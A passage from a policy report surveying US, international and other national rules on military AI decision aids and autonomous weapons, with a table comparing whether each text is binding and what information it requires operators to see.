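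NSPM-11 covers AI throughout national security, including decision aids. It requires testing and calls for training on what AI systems can and cannot do, but does not list anything that a user must see. People outside the government cannot enforce it in court. The memorandum cancelled an earlier presidential memorandum and the guidance issued with it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless the AI had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained people. The new memorandum does not repeat this rule, but it orders a new AI governance policy and a classified annex, either of which might.

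In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define the phrase. The committee's draft would add some detail by requiring systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies. According to Price (2026) in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

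International texts cover more kinds of system but require less. The non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on military AI explicitly includes decision-support systems, and asks states to make design methods, data sources and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel. The talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern only autonomous weapons. A draft from May 2025 calls for human judgment and control suited to the context, but it does not cover a commander who approves each target. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 covered military AI more broadly. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch complains that states' declarations so far keep to abstract language about "responsibility".

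The Red Cross argued in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that decision aids should support human judgment and not replace it. The submission carries weight with lawyers but is not legally binding.

Israel's military also says publicly that analysts using targeting aids must examine each target independently. Military orders to that effect would bind Israeli personnel, but a public statement about them doesn't let outsiders check what an analyst sees.

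In a 2019 paper for the UN weapons talks, Australia described its approach to controlling autonomous weapons, with checks from design and testing through to review after use. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from Australia's defence science agency, covers military AI more widely and includes traceability among its main concerns, but it is not official policy.

| Text | Binding? | Covers decision aids? | Information it requires on screen |
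|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the Department of Defense | Only as part of a weapon system | System status |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes, on US agencies | Yes | None named |
| US Senate committee draft (2026) | Only if enacted | It addresses military AI as well as weapons | "Adequate" monitoring data |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | None named |
| UN weapons-convention draft (May 2025) | No | No | No list for aids |
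| Red Cross submission (2025) | No | Yes | General principles |
| Israeli military statements (2024) | Not in themselves | Yes | None published |
| Australian paper (2019) | No | No | No list for aids |

A force can write display and record-keeping requirements into the contract when it buys an aid, without waiting for any of these texts to change. The requirements also cost least to add at that point.
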